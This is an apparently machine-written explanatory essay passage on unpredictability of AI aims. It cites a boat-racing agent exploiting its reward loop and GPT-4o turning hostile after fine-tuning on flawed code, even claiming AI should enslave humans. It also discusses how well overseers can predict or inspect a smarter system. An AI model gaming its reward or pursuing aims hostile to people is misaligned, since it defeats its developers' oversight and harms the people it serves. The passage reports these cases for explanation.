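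AI systems can be just as unfamiliar. Deep Blue's programmers specified what counted as winning, but developers of modern systems do not write in aims directly. They reward a system for certain results during training and find out afterwards what it has learned to pursue. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game by rewarding points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Anyone watching could understand what the boat was doing, but the designers had not expected it.

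In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the examples did not mention. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The training had not made the model smarter, and its general ability afterwards was far easier to predict than its apparent aims.

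Testing in a wide range of situations and more research on training can reduce surprises of this kind, but neither would remove Vingean uncertainty. Deep Blue's programmers understood its method completely and still could not predict its moves. It can be hard to tell why a system acted strangely, because the action may be a mistake, an exploited loophole or a good plan that nobody else has seen. If such actions keep achieving what the developers wanted, superior ability is the more likely explanation, but if they mostly achieve something else, the developers have probably misunderstood what they trained.

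Not knowing a system's aim also makes the outcome harder to predict, and being able to predict the outcome is the most comforting part of Vingean uncertainty. Knowing that a system is very good at achieving its aim tells us little about the result unless we know the aim. The aim matters more as the system becomes more capable, because a weak system with a strange aim will often fail to achieve it.

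### What changes when the gap is small

A slightly smarter system's actions are easier to guess than a much smarter system's, but the result of any single contest with it is harder to predict. In chess, a player rated 700 points higher will almost certainly win, while a player rated 100 points higher reliably comes out ahead only over a long series of games. People can therefore expect to recognise most of what a slightly smarter system does, and to beat it in some contests.

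A small gain in intelligence can cross the threshold for a new ability, so a slightly smarter system may be able to do much more. We can't infer a system's aims from the size of the gap between its intelligence and ours. A machine slightly less or slightly more intelligent than people could have exactly the aims its developers wanted, or aims that nobody intended.

If a system makes 1,000 important decisions and its overseers would have foreseen 99 percent of them, ten will still surprise them. How much those surprises matter depends on whether people can undo the decisions. If the system proposes changes to a company's website, dealing with all ten may take an afternoon, but even one may be unacceptable if the system controls something that cannot be switched back.

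Overseers also don't have to predict an action if they can inspect it before it takes effect. Many chess players who would never have found a grandmaster's move can see why it works once it is on the board, especially if someone shows them what follows. This should be easier when the gap in skill is small, because the reasoning behind the move will be closer to reasoning they already know. Inspection doesn't help with a move whose purpose becomes clear only 20 moves later, or with a system that acts faster than anyone can check.
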